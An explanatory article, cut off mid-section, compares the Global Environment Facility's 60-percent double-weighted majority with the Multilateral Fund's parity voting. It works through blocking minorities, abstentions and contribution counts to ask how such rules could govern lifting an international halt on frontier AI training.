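# Double-majority and parity voting in the Global Environment Facility and the Multilateral Fund, and their use for lifting an AI halt

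## Background: votes that need two majorities, and the decision to end an AI halt

A double majority is a voting rule that requires a proposal to pass two separate counts of the same vote. It suits bodies whose members are legally equal but very unequal in something else, usually money or population. Two environmental funds use versions of it so that neither rich nor poor countries can decide alone. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) counts the countries in favour and then the money those countries have contributed. The Multilateral Fund serves the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. It divides its governing committee into developing and developed countries and requires a majority in each half.

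Any international agreement to stop training the most capable AI models would face a similar division. Some states have the computing power to train these models and most do not, but all would live with the consequences. Someone would eventually have to decide whether to end the halt. The two funds are working precedents for sharing a decision between unequal sides, though imperfect ones, because they allocate money and an AI halt would forbid an activity.

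### The two funds

The GEF pays developing countries, and countries in transition from central planning to markets, for the extra cost of making a project benefit the global environment as well as the country that carries it out. Its projects cover biodiversity, climate change, international waters, land degradation, and chemicals and waste. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Eighth GEF Assembly and 71st Meeting of the GEF Council* (2026), the GEF began in 1991 as a pilot programme inside the World Bank and became a separate institution in 1994, after developing countries objected to the Bank's practice of weighting votes by shareholding. Its 186 member states are called Participants. Donors pledge new money every four years in a round called a replenishment, and the latest produced initial pledges of $3.9 billion, compared with $5.3 billion in the round before. The GEF has had 40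 donors so far, including Bangladesh, China, India and Nigeria, so some countries both give and receive. All Participants meet in an Assembly every four years, but a Council of 32 members takes most of the decisions. Each Council member represents a constituency of one or more Participants. Developed countries hold 14 of the seats, developing countries 16, and countries in transition two.

The Multilateral Fund has a narrower purpose. It pays developing countries to give up substances that destroy ozone and to cut back hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate. The money goes toward closing factories, converting production lines, and training technicians and customs officers. The more than 140 countries that qualify are called Article 5 parties, after the article of the treaty that gives them later deadlines. The non-Article 5 parties pay, on a scale based on their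 shares of the United Nations budget. Australia's share for 2021–2023, for instance, was 2.21 percent on the UN scale and 3.63 percent of contributions to the Fund, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex*. Countries that contribute more do not get extra votes. The Fund is run by an Executive Committee of fourteen members, seven from each group. In 2025 these included China, Lesotho and Togo from the Article 5 parties and Japan, Lithuania and the United States from the non-Article 5 parties, according to the Multilateral Fund. Between 1991 and mid-2025 the committee approved about $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier rounds, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

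### Four ways of counting a vote

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Al Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, judge every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the difficulty of designing a rule that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects its members' legitimate interests. A fund shared by five imaginary states illustrates the trade-off. State A has contributed $40 of every $100 in the fund, state B $30, and states C, D and E $10 each.

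If each state has one vote and three votes pass a motion, C, D and E can spend A's and B's money without their consent. The United Nations gives each member one vote. In *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*, O'Neill and Peleg (2000) noted that Japan was then paying 1,600 times as much as Bangladesh into the regular UN budget.

Weighting votes by contribution creates the opposite problem. A and B together hold 70 of the 100 votes and can pass a decision without anyone else. The International Monetary Fund softens this by giving every member some "basic votes" regardless of size, but growth and inflation had shrunk these to about 2 percent of the total when O'Neill and Peleg wrote. Requiring unanimity protects every member, but it lets E, which contributes a tenth of the money, block any decision.

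The remaining method is to require two majorities at once. O'Neill and Peleg found an early case in Kremsier, in seventeenth-century Moravia, where a Jewish community was choosing a shamash, or synagogue attendant. Forty of the forty-five members backed one candidate. The five against were a rich man, his two sons and his two sons-in-law, who together paid 60 percent of the tithes, and an old local rule required a majority of both people and money. Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal upheld the rule, but he re-examined who was actually paying for the post, found that the popular candidate's supporters contributed most of the money, and let the appointment go ahead. O'Neill and Peleg recommend the method to international organisations under the name "voting by count and account". Each member votes once, and the vote goes into two tallies, one of members and one of contributions.

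In the five-state fund, a motion would now need the support of at least three states that together contribute more than $50 of every $100. A and B can't pass a motion alone because they are only two states, and C, D and E can't because they contribute only $30. A, B and E together can pass one, and so can B, C, D and E.

Two majorities can also mean a majority in each of two groups, which is called parity voting. If A and B are in one group, C, D and E are in the other, and money doesn't count, a motion needs A, B and at least two of the other three. Both A and B must agree because one vote out of two is not a majority.

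| Rule | Who can pass a motion without the other side | What A and B need in order to block | What C, D and E need in order to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | C, D and E | They cannot block by themselves | All three |
| Votes weighted by contribution | A and B | Both | They cannot block by themselves |
| Unanimity | Nobody | Either one | Any one |
| Majority of states and of contributions | Nobody | Both | All three |
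| Majority in each group | Nobody | Either one | Any two |

Both forms of double majority keep either side from acting alone, but they differ in how united the poorer states must be to block A and B. A and B need to win over only one of the three poorer states if votes are counted by state and by contribution, but two under parity voting.

### Blocking minorities and default outcomes

A blocking minority is the smallest set of members whose refusal defeats a proposal. In the five-state fund, that is any three states under one vote per state, and any single state under unanimity. If a proposal needs a majority of both states and contributions, two states can block it, provided that A is one of them. For example, if A and C refuse, the other three hold exactly $50 of every $100, which is not more than half. A can therefore block with one ally from either side, while C, D and E must all refuse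 if neither A nor B joins them.

Small changes in a rule can shift this power in ways that are easy to miss. O'Neill and Peleg give the example of three voters with weights of 1, 3 and 3. If a motion needs 4 of the 7 votes, any two voters can pass it, so the smallest is as powerful as the others. If it needs 5, the smallest voter can never change the outcome. They also suspect that bodies which set both thresholds above one half, as the GEF does with its 60 percent on each count, wanted to favour the status quo. They calculate that requiring 50 percent on both counts is only slightly more conservative than an ordinary majority.

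The Council of the European Union, where national governments adopt EU laws, ordinarily needs the support of 55 percent of the member states with 65 percent of the population. Blocking a law takes at least four states, however populous they are, according to the Council's *Qualified majority* page. This sensibly stops two or three big countries from obstructing the rest. In the five-state fund, a minimum of three blockers would remove the rich states' protection, since C, D and E could pass a motion that A and B both opposed. An abstention in the EU Council counts as a vote against.

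The effect of blocking a proposal depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if no proposal passes. In a fund, the money stays where it is. Suppose instead that the five states have agreed to ban some activity, that the weights now measure their capacity for it, and that A and B want to resume while C, D and E do not. Lifting the ban requires the votes of three states and more than half of the capacity. A and B cannot find a third state, so the ban continues, and C, D and E get what they want just by voting against the motion.

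If the ban instead expired after five years unless the members voted to renew it, A and B could end it by refusing to renew, even with the same states, weights and thresholds. C, D and E would have three states in favor of renewal but only 30 percent of the capacity. The power to block a vote is useful only to a member that can accept the default outcome.

### What an AI halt is, and who would decide its end

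An AI halt is an international agreement under which states stop training frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, until a stated body ends the halt or a stated condition is met. Lifting a halt means deciding to end all or part of it. No such agreement is in force, though several people have proposed one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has drafted a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft's first article, which would forbid signatories to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it.

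A treaty that halts AI development needs a way to decide when the halt ends, because a date set in advance has no connection with whether the danger that prompted the halt has passed. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would last until AI development is no longer "catastrophically dangerous". Its possible conditions for lifting the halt include an alignment research field (which works on making AI systems act as intended) with a record of success over years, and an established consensus that the field's methods are effective. The draft leaves the details open to debate. No instrument measures either condition, so someone has to judge how many years are enough and whose agreement makes a consensus, and states with different stakes are likely to judge differently.

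Those stakes divide states roughly into two groups. Resource holders have a large share of whatever resource a voting rule counts, which is money in the two funds and AI computing power in a halt. Non-frontier states lack the computing power to train the most capable models.

A non-frontier state has reason to fear that the resource holders will agree among themselves that the danger is over. They would gain most of the commercial and military advantage from resuming, while a catastrophic mistake would harm everyone. Such a state may also fear a partial lifting that licenses only the present leaders to train. Users outside the United States have already, on a small scale, lost access to AI models because of a government in which they had no say. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and, according to the Australian Institute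 of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. That order concerned the use of finished models rather than the training of new ones.

Resource holders have the opposite worry, that a halt will last too long. They lose more from a halt than states that could not have trained a frontier model anyway, and a majority of such states might keep it going for years after the case for it had weakened, or demand something in return for ending it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement signed by the NATO countries and China, and still allows for non-signatories with much less, but not negligible, capability to develop frontier AI. Those states would gain on a resource holder bound by a vote it could not win. O'Neill and Peleg warn that large members with too little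 say may participate less, or use their influence behind the scenes to undo the organisation's decisions. In an AI halt, participating less could mean starting to train again.

So each side could be hurt by lifting the halt too early or too late, even if the sides would weigh the two mistakes differently. When a vote in one of the funds fails, a project goes without money and its backers can try again at a later meeting, whereas a failed vote to lift a halt keeps a prohibition in force against states that want to act and have the means to do so. Requiring a double majority to lift the halt would guard against lifting it too early but could make lifting it too late more likely.

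Can one voting rule let resource holders and non-frontier states each block the lifting of an AI halt, and is that power the protection each group needs?

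## The Global Environment Facility's rule: 60 percent of members and 60 percent of contributions

When governments made the GEF a separate institution in 1994, they had to choose between two ways of counting votes.

### The 1994 settlement

The French prime minister proposed what became the Global Environment Facility at the 1989 annual meeting of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. He called for a fund of voluntary grants for the global environment and offered 900 million francs over three years, and West Germany supported him. Boisson de Chazournes (2005), in *The Global Environment Facility (GEF)*, explains that developed countries liked the proposal partly because it would pre-empt rival schemes at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. They also needed developing countries to cooperate, because the problems were global. Some European governments expected the three-year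 pilot to grow into a permanent organisation, while the United States thought it would become obsolete once the World Bank had made the global environment part of its ordinary work.

Developing countries joined the pilot on poor terms, since they had to pay to take part. The tables in the GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* show that most of those that joined, including Brazil, China, Egypt and India, pledged 4 million special drawing rights (SDRs) each. The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and the GEF uses it to compare contributions in different currencies. Before Rio, developing countries and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called for one or more new "green funds". Developed countries refused to consider a new institution, so the debate turned to reforming the GEF.

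Developing countries wanted a fund that all states could join and help run, with open decision-making. They wanted the World Bank to be accountable to recipients as well as donors, and they wanted more money on top of existing aid. The donors were used to the World Bank's system of weighting votes by shareholding.

Representatives of 73 states accepted the Instrument, the GEF's founding document, in Geneva in March 1994. They also agreed there on a first replenishment of $2 billion. Developing countries no longer had to pay to join. Boisson de Chazournes describes the double weighted majority as a response to both sides, because one vote per state met the demand for universality and counting contributions gave donors a possible veto.

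The negotiators kept both methods of counting rather than finding a halfway point between them, and each side gave up the chance to win on its own count alone. This probably made the rule easier to accept, since every delegation could report at home that its side still had a veto. It also made decisions harder to reach than under either method by itself.

### From consensus to a roll call

The voting rule is in paragraph 26 of the Instrument (paragraph 25 in older sources). Under the current text, in GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), the Assembly can decide only by consensus, meaning that a decision passes without a vote because no member formally objects. The Council also tries for consensus first, but any Council member may require a formal vote on a matter of substance if the members and chair have made "all practicable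 efforts" and consensus still appears unattainable.

Any one member can request a formal vote, whether it represents a single large donor or a group of small recipients, and the others cannot vote down the request. The condition that the Council must first try to reach consensus is vaguer. Under the Council's rules of procedure, reprinted in GEF (2024), the chair ascertains whether there is a consensus, but neither document names anyone to judge whether the Council has tried hard enough to reach one. A chair who wanted to prolong the discussion would have some room to do so.

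In a formal vote, each of the 32 Council members casts the votes of the Participants in its constituency and has no vote of its own. It may cast those votes separately. If seven of the ten countries a member represents support a motion and three oppose it, the member can record seven votes in favour and three against, with each country's contributions counted on the same side as its vote. The division of Council seats between developed and developing countries therefore has no direct effect on the result. Paragraph 26 permits split votes but does not require them, so a country in a large constituency depends on its Council member to report its wishes faithfully.

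A motion passes if the Participants voting for it make up at least 60 percent of all Participants and have made at least 60 percent of all contributions. The name "double weighted majority" is slightly misleading, because only the count by contributions is weighted.

The text of a motion must go to all Council members in writing, and they can vote on it only at the following meeting. Regular meetings take place in June and December, so the usual wait is about six months. The chief executive officer (CEO), who heads the GEF's secretariat, and the Co-Chairperson, a Council member whom the others elect for a year, can shorten the wait by calling a special meeting with at least four weeks' notice. Either way, supporters have time to make concessions and opponents have time to find allies.

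When the Council does vote, it votes on any amendments first, starting with the one farthest from the original proposal. The chair draws a member's name by lot, and the roll call continues alphabetically from that name. Each member announces a yes, a no, an abstention or non-participation for the Participants it represents. The public summary of the meeting must record how each Participant voted. To stay neutral, the Co-Chairperson gives up the right to vote, and an alternate acts for the Co-Chairperson's constituency.

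The Council has a quicker procedure for decisions that can't wait for a regular meeting but don't justify a special one. The CEO sends members a proposed decision and gives them at least two weeks to comment. The decision passes unless someone objects, but if it has financial implications, two-thirds of the members (22 of 32) must also reply. An objection puts the proposal on the agenda of the next meeting, where the Council can vote without the usual further wait. Not responding usually helps a proposal pass under this procedure, unlike in a roll call, where not voting helps defeat it.

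Four Council members can also hold up an individual project. If they think it conflicts with the Instrument or with GEF policy, they can have the Council review it, and the CEO may then endorse it only if the Council finds that it complies. Without their request, the project could go ahead with no further Council decision. If the Council could not reach consensus, the project's supporters would need a double majority.

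### Decisions that need consensus

Changing the 60 percent thresholds requires amending the Instrument. The Council recommends an amendment, and the Assembly must approve it by consensus after taking into account the views of the World Bank, UNEP and the UN Development Programme. Those three organisations must then adopt the change under their own rules. Winding up the Instrument requires the same steps. The Council could in principle adopt its recommendation by a formal vote, but a single Participant could still block the amendment by objecting in the Assembly.

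The GEF has amended the Instrument despite this hurdle. Changes that the Council recommended in 2022 and 2023 went to the Assembly in Vancouver in August 2023. One of them let the GEF help fund a new UN agreement on marine life in the high seas. That change expanded the GEF's work without taking anything away from any Participant. But a proposal to lower one of the thresholds would weaken some Participants' veto, and those Participants could refuse it.

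The Council also needs consensus to amend its rules of procedure, so a majority cannot abolish the wait between a written motion and the vote. Governments thus protected the voting rule much more strongly than the decisions made under it. If they had set the thresholds wrongly, they could change them only if no Participant objected.

A decision to accept new money also has to go through the World Bank, which holds the fund's assets as Trustee. According to GEF's *Joint Summary of the Co-Chairs* (2026), the Council endorsed the ninth replenishment in June 2026 and asked the CEO to send a draft resolution to the Bank's Executive Directors for adoption. The last step therefore still rests with a body that votes by shareholding.

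### The count of Participants

Sixty percent of the GEF's 186 Participants is 111.6, so a motion needs 112 votes in favour, and 75 Participants can block it by withholding their votes. Both figures rise as countries join. In July 2005, when there were 176 Participants, a motion needed 106 votes and 71 Participants could block it.

The 75 can block the motion by abstaining, because the Instrument sets the threshold as a share of all Participants rather than of the votes cast. If 90 Participants vote in favour, 20 vote against and 76 abstain, the motion fails. It has the support of 82 percent of those who voted for or against, but only 48 percent of all Participants. Absence has the same effect. The Council can meet with 22 of its 32 members present, but the countries that the other ten represent still count toward the total.

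If all 40 countries that have ever contributed voted together, they would still need 72 of the other 146 Participants, about half. Those 146 could reach the required 112 members without any donor, and 75 of them, just over half, could block any motion. The developing countries among the 40 can join the 75 in blocking a motion, even though their contributions are small.

### The count of contributions

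A group of donors can block a motion if it holds more than 40 percent of total contributions. The Instrument's tables list each country's pledges for the pilot phase and the first three replenishments, which together ran from 1991 to 2006. As of September 2011, these pledges totaled SDR 5,241 million. The tables show pledges rather than payments, and they omit projects that some countries financed alongside the pilot, which the voting rule also counts, but they are good enough to show how the test works.

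| Donor | Pledges, pilot phase to third replenishment (SDR million) | Share of all pledges |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 959.4 | 18.3% |
| Japan | 957.4 | 18.3% |
| Germany | 673.3 | 12.8% |
| France | 446.7 | 8.5% |
| United Kingdom | 401.9 | 7.7% |
| Italy | 289.8 | 5.5% |
| Canada | 223.6 | 4.3% |
| Netherlands | 204.2 | 3.9% |
| All other donors | 1,084.4 | 20.7% |

On these figures, no one donor or pair of donors could block a decision. The United States and Japan come closest, with 36.6 percent between them. Adding any one of the other six countries in the table would take them past 40 percent, but adding Sweden, the ninth-largest donor, would bring them only to 39.7 percent.

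Every blocking group of three must include both the United States and Japan. Without Japan, the largest group of three is the United States, Germany and France, which together provide only 39.7 percent of contributions. If the United States and Japan both support a motion, it fails only if at least six other donors refuse.

The five largest donors together account for 65.6 percent of contributions, enough to meet the 60 percent threshold for contributions, but they would need another 107 Participants to meet the threshold for members. China and India together account for only 0.9 percent of contributions, so the donors' veto was in practice a veto for developed countries.

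If the founders had required only a bare majority on each count, blocking a decision would take 93 Participants, or donors with at least half of all contributions. The United States, Japan and Germany together account for 49.4 percent of contributions, so they would narrowly fail to block. Under the 60 percent rule they can block by a wide margin, and the United States and Japan can do so with a donor as small as the Netherlands in place of Germany. Developing countries also gain, because they need 18 fewer states to block. The higher threshold therefore strengthened both vetoes and made it harder for the Council to act.

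Both sides can block, but three large donors can agree on a position much more easily than 75 governments can. The 75 can block just by abstaining or staying away, though, so they don't need to agree on a reason for refusing or even have the same one.

Donors' shares have changed since those early rounds. In the fifth replenishment, which began in 2010, the United States provided 16.2 percent of new pledges, down from 21.3 percent in the first, while the United Kingdom's share rose from 6.7 to 9.3 percent. The pledges in the table make up only about 30 percent of the SDR 17,410 million that donors had pledged by September 2025 (GEF 2025).

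A single donor is nevertheless very unlikely to hold a veto today. To hold 40 percent of all pledges, the United States would need to have provided about 57 percent of the new money in the fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth replenishments combined. Its share was below 22 percent in each of the first three and in the fifth. Japan would need to have provided about half of everything pledged since 2006, compared with about a fifth in each of the first three replenishments. It is less certain which groups of three donors could block a decision now. Some of the early combinations were less than half a percentage point short of 40 percent, and later pledges could easily have moved them above it or further below it.

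### What counts as a contribution

The Instrument defines total contributions as the "actual cumulative contributions" to the GEF Trust Fund in every replenishment, plus payments to the pilot fund and the grant value of projects that countries financed alongside that pilot fund. A donor's weight is therefore based on its total contributions since 1991.

"Actual" most naturally means that a pledge adds nothing to a donor's voting weight until the donor pays it. According to GEF (2025), a donor deposits an instrument of commitment, a document that legally binds it to pay, and then normally pays in four equal annual instalments. A government that still needs its legislature's approval can commit to part of the sum and promise its best efforts for the rest. On this reading, a donor's weight grows with each instalment it pays, and arrears do not count.

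By May 2026 donors had paid about 88 percent of their commitments to the eighth replenishment, according to GEF (2026). The unpaid remainder, about SDR 390 million, was roughly 2 percent of all pledges since 1991. That amount could decide a close vote but would make little difference to most votes.

A donor may pay an instalment with a promissory note, which the Trustee cashes over a period of up to ten years. The Trustee's reports treat these notes as payment, but paragraph 26 does not mention them. Uncashed notes made up 26 percent of the $6.8 billion in the fund in September 2025, so excluding them could noticeably change the voting weights of donors that rely on them.

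Currency conversion can also change a donor's weight. The United States pledged $430 million in each of the first three replenishments, but the Instrument's tables record this as SDR 307 million, 313 million and 339 million because exchange rates moved. A donor that pays early can also take a credit that raises the recorded value of its contribution. China contributed SDR 7.5 million to the third replenishment, but the tables record SDR 8.44 million. Paragraph 26 has no instructions on exchange rates or credits, so the Trustee's accounting methods could decide a close vote.

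Donors' shares of the running total change slowly. The eighth replenishment accounts for about 19 percent of all pledges up to September 2025, so a new donor that provided a tenth of that round would hold less than 2 percent of the total once it had paid in full. A donor that stops giving keeps credit for what it has already paid, and its share shrinks only as others pay more. The United States' pledges to the first, second, third and fifth replenishments alone make up 7.7 percent of the total.

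Paragraph 26 also does not adjust past contributions for inflation. A million SDRs contributed in 1994 counts the same as a million contributed in 2025, although it could buy more at the time. The GEF did adjust for inflation when it raised the minimum contribution for a seat in the replenishment talks from SDR 4 million to SDR 4.5 million for the ninth round.

Cumulative contributions are a reasonable basis for voting on how to spend a common fund, because they give more say to the countries that paid for it. They also prevent a donor from buying a large share of the vote with one big payment just before a contested decision. But they measure past giving rather than present wealth, so a country can become much richer without gaining voting weight until it gives more.

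The rule is less clear about the weight of a country that leaves. A Participant can withdraw by depositing a notice with the CEO, and the withdrawal takes effect on deposit. Its Council member can then no longer cast its votes, and the number of Participants falls by one. But the definition of total contributions makes no exception for former Participants. On a literal reading, the country's past contributions stay in the total but nobody can vote with them, so they count against every later motion.

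Suppose the United States had withdrawn when contributions stood as in the table, and its contributions still counted toward the total. The other donors would hold 81.7 percent of the total, so passing a motion with 60 percent would take about 73 percent of their combined contributions. Japan and the Netherlands together could then block a motion. If the Council instead removed the American contributions from the total, even Japan and Germany together would hold only 38.1 percent and would need a third donor to block.

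The second reading is more workable, because the first would let a departing donor obstruct the fund indefinitely without contributing any more money. The remaining Participants could presumably agree to adopt the second reading, but they would need consensus to write it into the Instrument, and any donor with a stronger veto under the literal reading would have a reason to object.

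## The Multilateral Fund's rule: a majority in each of two equal groups

Each of the fourteen members of the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee has one vote, whatever it pays, so the Fund does not need to define a contribution for voting purposes. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a journal case study, calls the equal voting power of developing countries an "almost revolutionary precedent".

### Who sits on the committee

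The Article 5 and non-Article 5 parties each choose their own seven members. The Meeting of the Parties, a yearly gathering of all the countries in the treaty, then endorses both lists. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* reserve two Article 5 seats each for Africa, for Asia and the Pacific, and for Latin America and the Caribbean. The seventh seat rotates among those three regions and a fourth, Eastern Europe and Central Asia. An African country will fill it in 2027, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). A region can therefore have at most three seats, and it would need four to block a decision by itself.

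The non-Article 5 seats have no regional split, and no country in either group has a permanent seat. Members serve for one calendar year, but a group can choose the same country again. The United States, Japan, Belgium, Cuba and Lesotho sat on the committee in both 2025 and 2026. A member casts only its own vote, whereas a GEF Council member casts the votes of every country in its constituency. Most parties therefore have no vote in the committee in a given year and influence it mainly through their group's choice of members.

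The chair alternates each year between the two groups, and the vice-chair comes from the other group. Lesotho's representative is chair for 2026 and Australia's is vice-chair, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/19* records. Both officers must agree to the provisional agenda, so the chair's group cannot set it alone. The chair's country can still vote.

### Ten votes, at least four from each group

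The committee must decide by consensus whenever possible. If members have exhausted all efforts to reach consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 members and a majority of the non-Article 5 members. As in the GEF, nobody has the formal role of judging whether members have tried hard enough to agree. But the committee can vote without waiting for its next meeting. Members can normally vote on a proposal the day after they receive it, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Conference of the Parties*, which also govern meetings under the Montreal Protocol and fill gaps in the committee's own rules.

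Two-thirds of fourteen is nine and a third, so if everyone votes, a proposal needs ten votes in favour. A majority of seven is four.

| Yes votes from one group | Yes votes needed from the other group | Test that sets this number |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Majority of the group |
| 6 | 4 | Both |
| 5 | 5 | Two-thirds of all votes |
| 4 | 6 | Two-thirds of all votes |
| 3 or fewer | The proposal fails | Majority of the group |

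A proposal passes with six votes from one group and four from the other, or with five from each. It fails with seven and three, which also total ten, because three is not a majority of seven. Four votes from each group are a majority in both, but the proposal still fails because they total only eight.

Four members can block a proposal if they all belong to the same group. If the opponents come from both groups, blocking a proposal takes five. With only four opponents split between the groups, the proposal still has ten votes in favour and a majority in each group, so it passes.

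The two-thirds test is the treaty's ordinary requirement for decisions of substance, and the fund's rule adds the two group majorities. When all fourteen members vote, the addition makes little difference. A proposal needs ten votes to pass the two-thirds test, and each group has only seven, so at least three votes must come from each group. The group majorities raise that minimum to four. They change the result only when all seven members of one group and exactly three of the other support a proposal.

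The two-thirds test has a much larger effect on how easily the committee can act. There are 4,096 possible sets of yes votes that include a majority of each group, but only 1,401 of them have the ten or more votes needed to pass the two-thirds test. Without that test, a proposal could pass with three members of each group opposed. The test lets five members block a proposal even if they are a minority in each group, such as two donors and three recipients.

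### Abstaining from the vote

Abstentions change this arithmetic. The Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Executive Committee* do not define "present and voting", so the definition in the general rules applies. It covers only parties that are present and vote yes or no, so abstainers are not counted.

Suppose all seven non-Article 5 members vote for a proposal that most Article 5 members dislike. The table compares the usual reading of the committee's rule with a stricter one that would require two-thirds of all fourteen members and a majority of all seven members in each group.

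| How the Article 5 members vote | Yes votes, out of all votes cast | Result under "present and voting" | Result if every member counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes, 4 no | 10 of 14 | Fails | Fails |
| 3 yes, 4 abstain | 10 of 10 | Passes | Fails |
| 1 yes, 6 abstain | 8 of 8 | Passes | Fails |
| 1 yes, 1 no, 5 abstain | 8 of 9 | Fails | Fails |
| 1 no, 6 abstain | 7 of 8 | Fails | Fails |

Four Article 5 members can stop the proposal by voting no, but not by abstaining. If six abstain, the seventh alone decides whether the proposal passes. Members who abstain thus leave their group's veto to those who still vote, and the other side may need to persuade only one of them.

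Abstentions also make the two-thirds test easier to meet. A proposal with four votes from each group fails if the other six members vote no. If two of those six abstain instead, it has eight of the twelve votes cast, exactly two-thirds, and passes.

The rules do not cover a case where all seven members of a group abstain. The proposal would presumably fail, because no majority of that group would have voted for it.

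In the committee's voting clause, "present and voting" follows the non-Article 5 majority but not the Article 5 majority, whereas the parallel clause for the Meeting of the Parties, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, repeats the words for each group. The omission is more likely a drafting slip than a deliberate difference, but an Article 5 member could use it to argue that its group's majority always means four of seven, however many abstain. Both votes that pass in the table would then fail. That reading would also give the Article 5 group a stronger veto than the other group for no evident reason.

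Staying away can block a decision more effectively than abstaining, because members who abstain still count toward the quorum, the number who must be present for a decision. The committee's own rules set no quorum. The general rules require two-thirds of the parties at a full meeting and a simple majority in a smaller committee, which would mean ten or eight of the committee's fourteen members. Either way, seven members are too few, so a whole group can prevent a decision by walking out.

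An abstention in the GEF has the same effect as a no, so a government can help defeat a proposal it dislikes without openly opposing it, whereas in the Multilateral Fund it has to vote no. The fund's method prevents indifferent or absent members from obstructing the rest, which can make a large difference in a full Meeting of the Parties. Of the treaty's 198 parties, 151 registered for an extraordinary meeting in July 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026). About 100 votes could have met the two-thirds test among those present, compared with 132 if the test had applied to the whole membership.

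### Money, population and chemicals

For 2024–2026, the United States owes 22 percent of contributions to the fund, or $38.5 million a year, and Kazakhstan owes 0.2 percent, or less than $400,000 a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. Each had one vote on the committee in 2026. Germany and the United Kingdom, the third- and fourth-largest contributors, had no vote that year.

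The United States, Japan and France together owe 43 percent of contributions, which would be enough for a veto in the GEF, but in the 2026 committee they could not block a proposal by themselves. Australia, Austria, Belgium and Kazakhstan, which together owe about 6 percent, could form the non-Article 5 majority and pass it with six Article 5 members. The rule therefore protects donors as a group, and the largest donors need support from smaller ones to block a proposal.

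A country's population does not affect its vote either. India and Lesotho had one vote each in 2026, although India has roughly 600 times as many people. A country's production or use of the chemicals that the treaty controls also has no effect, because the parties abandoned that measure in their London bargain of 1990. China, the largest producer of hydrofluorocarbons, had one vote in the committee in 2025 and none in 2026.

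This makes the votes easy to count, since nobody has to agree on a measure of wealth or use, or update it as countries change. But it also makes the boundary between the two groups very important, because a country's group determines which majority its vote counts toward.

### What the committee decides and what the parties keep

The Executive Committee sets the criteria for funding projects. It also divides the money among the UN agencies and the World Bank, which carry out most of the work, and checks how they spend it. The committee approves projects that cost the fund more than $500,000. Developing countries that disagree with a decision on a smaller project can ask the committee to review it. According to the Multilateral Fund, a donor may spend up to 20 percent of its contribution on eligible projects that it arranges directly with developing countries, but the committee checks each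 year that this spending meets the parties' criteria. Each recipient country can also veto projects on its own territory, because the fund needs its agreement.

The Meeting of the Parties decides the fund's overall policies, its budget for each three-year period and each donor's percentage share. If it cannot reach consensus, it uses the same formula as the committee, which requires two-thirds of those present and voting and a majority of each group. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Meeting had always reached consensus up to July 2026.

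The formula works differently in the full Meeting because the groups are unequal. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) counts 147 Article 5 countries, which leaves about 50 others. If all of them voted, two-thirds would be 132, and the Article 5 parties could reach that without any donor votes. The group majority, which rarely matters in the committee, is the donors' main protection in the full Meeting, where about 25 of them can block any proposal by voting no. The Article 5 parties' main protection is the two-thirds requirement. Even with every donor in favour, a proposal would need about 82 Article 5 votes to reach two-thirds, which is more than half of that group.

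The European Union's 27 member states all belong to the non-Article 5 group, and if they vote the same way, they can decide whether the group has a majority. The 27 owe about 41 percent of contributions, so the result is less lopsided than the votes of the smaller donors in the committee. But the United States and Japan, the two largest contributors, together owe 36 percent and still cannot block a budget that the 27 support.

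The parties also control the committee's voting rule, which is in the terms of reference. They can change those terms by the same formula, as they did in 2004 over the rotating seat. A single objector can block a change to the GEF's thresholds, but blocking a change to the committee's rule takes as many opponents as blocking an ordinary financial decision. Each group can still protect its veto, because a majority of its voting members would have to agree to remove it.

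The committee has some influence over how much of the approved money reaches projects, but it cannot spend more than the parties provide, even if all fourteen members agree that developing countries need more. The parties set a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026 and told the committee to commit all of it, as far as possible, by the end of 2026. In December 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complained that plenty of the money remained and urged members to spend it. A committee can run short of projects that are ready to fund, so unspent money does not show that either group was blocking projects.

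The negotiations over the 2027–2029 budget show how much that limit matters. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks. The parties agreed on $695 million, between 41 and 57 percent of the estimate. New contributions fell to $360 million, from $525.6 million in the previous round. The Article 5 parties could not have voted through a larger budget without a majority of the donors. They could have rejected the proposed one, but that would have left the fund, at least temporarily, with only the $335 million carried over.

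## How the Montreal Protocol gave up voting weighted by consumption

The Montreal Protocol's parties also vote on the controls, which set how much of each chemical countries may make and use and when they must stop. The 1987 treaty weighted these votes, as the GEF's rule does, but by use of the chemicals rather than by money contributed. The countries doing most of the damage to the ozone layer therefore had the most say over how quickly everyone would stop. The parties dropped this weighting in London in June 1990, as part of the bargain that created the Multilateral Fund.

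### Three uses of consumption in 1987

The original treaty controlled chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigeration, foams and solvents, and halons, used to put out fires. A country's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by its power to destroy ozone.

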